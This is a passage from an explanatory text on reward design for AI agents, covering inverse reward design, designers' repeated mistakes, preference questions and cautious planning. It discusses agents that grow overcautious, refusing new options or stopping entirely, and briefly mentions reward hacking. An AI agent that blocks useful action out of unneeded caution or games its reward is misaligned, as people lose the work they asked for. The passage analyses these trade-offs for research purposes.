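A more serious problem is that the model represents a designer's mistakes as random, so it allows for missing the best reward now and then but not for making the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Most of the invalid rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty study came from one habit, scoring each state by how good it seemed. When food and water were far apart, P23's reward made staying at the water the best policy. Under inverse reward design, this would count as evidence that P23 wanted the agent to stay there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and propose studying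 systematic errors with real people.

Combining several rewards can make this worse. Ratner and colleagues assume that the designer's choices in different environments are independent, given what she wants. At β = 0.1, one mistaken reward of the kind in the grass example gives the wrong weight a probability of 60%. If she repeats the mistake in five similar environments, the probability rises to 88%, although the repetitions add no real evidence.

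The model also needs to predict how the robot behaves under each reward. If Alice tuned her reward on an agent that had not finished learning, she approved of that agent's behaviour, not of the best behaviour under the formula. The definition allows for this, because the program can use any model of the agent. But the program would then have to run reinforcement learning for every reward it considers, which He and Dragan call intractable.

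Comparison-based methods avoid modelling how people write rewards, but they rely on assumptions about how people answer. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, mistaken answers don't change the best weights in the limit of a very steep curve. One condition is that the expert gets each pair right more often than not. An expert who slips occasionally meets this condition, but one who always misjudges landings seen from one camera angle doesn't.

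Shi and Knox's procedure is more fragile, because it treats every answer as correct. Suppose a minute is really worth $5 but the person answers the first question wrongly. The range becomes $8 to $16, which permanently excludes the true value. No later answer can contradict the mistake, because the program asks only questions whose answer the remaining range leaves open. Shi and Knox present this lack of conflict as a strength, and it does save questions, but it also means that contradictions can't alert the designer to a mistake. To catch one, a designer could repeat a few early questions in a different form, or watch for later answers that all push the estimate towards the same edge of the range.

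### When caution stops useful action

A cautious robot avoids anything new, including things that would have been good. In the lava table, the robot gains 15 points by going around the lava if it is harmful, but loses 5 if it is harmless and 25 if it is valuable. If the three cases are equally likely, going around loses 5 points on average. Caution can still be worth it when the harm would be permanent, as when the lava would melt the robot.

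If lava blocks every route, the robot may stop altogether. One of the reference points used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues produces this behaviour, which they consider desirable when a robot has little information about what to do. It suits a robot on a lawn better than a car in the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping is also dangerous.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a newer paper, has the same difficulty. It also plans for the worst reward that fits the evidence, in this case a correlation with the written reward under a trusted policy. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward in situations that policy never reaches, so the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad there. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method produces a worst case that the designer can read as a list of weights. She can then see which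 possible trade-off the agent is guarding against and correct it if it is absurd.

The other approach is to ask the designer for more information. Mindermann and colleagues describe a program that books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She tunes its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, but the test involves no trade-off between price and flying overnight. The program later buys a cheap overnight ticket that she doesn't want. Inverse reward design would treat the weight on overnight flights as unknown, and a cautious program might then reject every overnight flight, however cheap.

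Their method instead asks Alice to choose between two rewards, one that would select an $8 daytime flight and one that would select a $6 overnight flight with the same number of stops. She picks the first, so avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. The questions make the designer compare options that are not the best available, while a single reward shows only which behaviour she likes best.

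Asking works well when someone has time to answer, as with flights. That is why He and Dragan ask during development. But a car that meets something new at 100 km/h has to act before anyone can reply.

Ratner and colleagues' robot has the opposite problem. It plans with average weights, so it isn't cautious at all. An agent trained on a single set of weights from Soft-TAC has the same problem. Shi and Knox end up with a region of possible weights, so a cautious planner could use the worst weights in it, though they don't propose this.

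A robot's caution depends on the lowest weight its prior allows. In the lava example, the straight route scores higher than the detour whenever a lava cell subtracts less than 5 points. If the prior goes down only to −4, the robot drives through the lava. If it goes down to −1,000, the robot will take a detour of hundreds of cells to avoid one unfamiliar patch of ground. The training data contain no lava and so can't determine this limit, which the designer has to choose by hand.
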